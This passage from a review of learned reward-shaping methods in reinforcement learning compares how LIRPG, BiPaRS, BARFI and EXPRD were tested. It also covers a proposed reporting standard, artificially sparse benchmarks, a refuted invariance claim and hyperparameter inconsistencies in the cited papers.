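| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIRPG | 15 Atari games, 50 million steps each | 5 | A2C with an equally well-tuned learning rate |
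| BiPaRS | Five MuJoCo bodies, up to 4.8 million steps | 10 | PPO without the hint on the same bodies |
| BARFI | HalfCheetah | 15 | The same learner with the task reward alone |
| EXPRD | 49-cell grid | 40 | An agent that copies the teacher's policy |

The methods with the most runs were thus tested in some of the smallest environments. EXPRD's gain in ROOM is far too large to be noise, but it comes from one grid. LIRPG was tested on many games, but its small gains are uncertain because each game had five runs.

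Bahrpeyma proposes a reporting standard that would make such results easier to interpret. Researchers would compare a changing reward with no shaping, with the best fixed potential, and with the same method after its reward stops changing. They would also put similar effort into tuning each method and test a deliberately bad hint. Bahrpeyma did not check how many published studies meet this standard. BiPaRS and BARFI both test bad hints, which is a strength, and BiPaRS also includes a useful simple baseline, the single learned weight.

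Another weakness is that researchers often make a task sparse by hiding rewards it normally provides. LIRPG's MuJoCo tests and SORS delayed rewards that the simulator gives at every step. Bahrpeyma warns that such tasks can keep a smooth structure that a learned potential can exploit, so the results may not carry over to naturally sparse tasks. He found no benchmark that combines naturally sparse rewards, hints of adjustable quality, changing targets and long tasks with several parts. He may have missed one, because his review followed citations and did not search databases systematically.

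Later researchers have mostly adapted LIRPG without repeating its Atari comparison, so their work doesn't test whether the original gains can be reproduced. Zheng and colleagues called for more experiments on when learned rewards help. *GREMLIN* tested DiscoRL's finished rule more directly, though at a much smaller scale.

Dynamic potential-based advice shows why rechecking matters. In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues refuted a 2015 claim that the method guaranteed policy invariance. They also found that correcting the method removed much of its benefit in their tests. By then, other researchers had adopted the original method.

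Small inconsistencies in the papers can also make the experiments hard to repeat exactly. For two versions of BiPaRS on MuJoCo, Hu and colleagues give an outer learning rate of 0.001 in the text but 0.0005 in the table of settings. Gupta and colleagues list buffer sizes of 25 to 1,000 episodes in their hyperparameter search, but their best CartPole setting uses 10,000.
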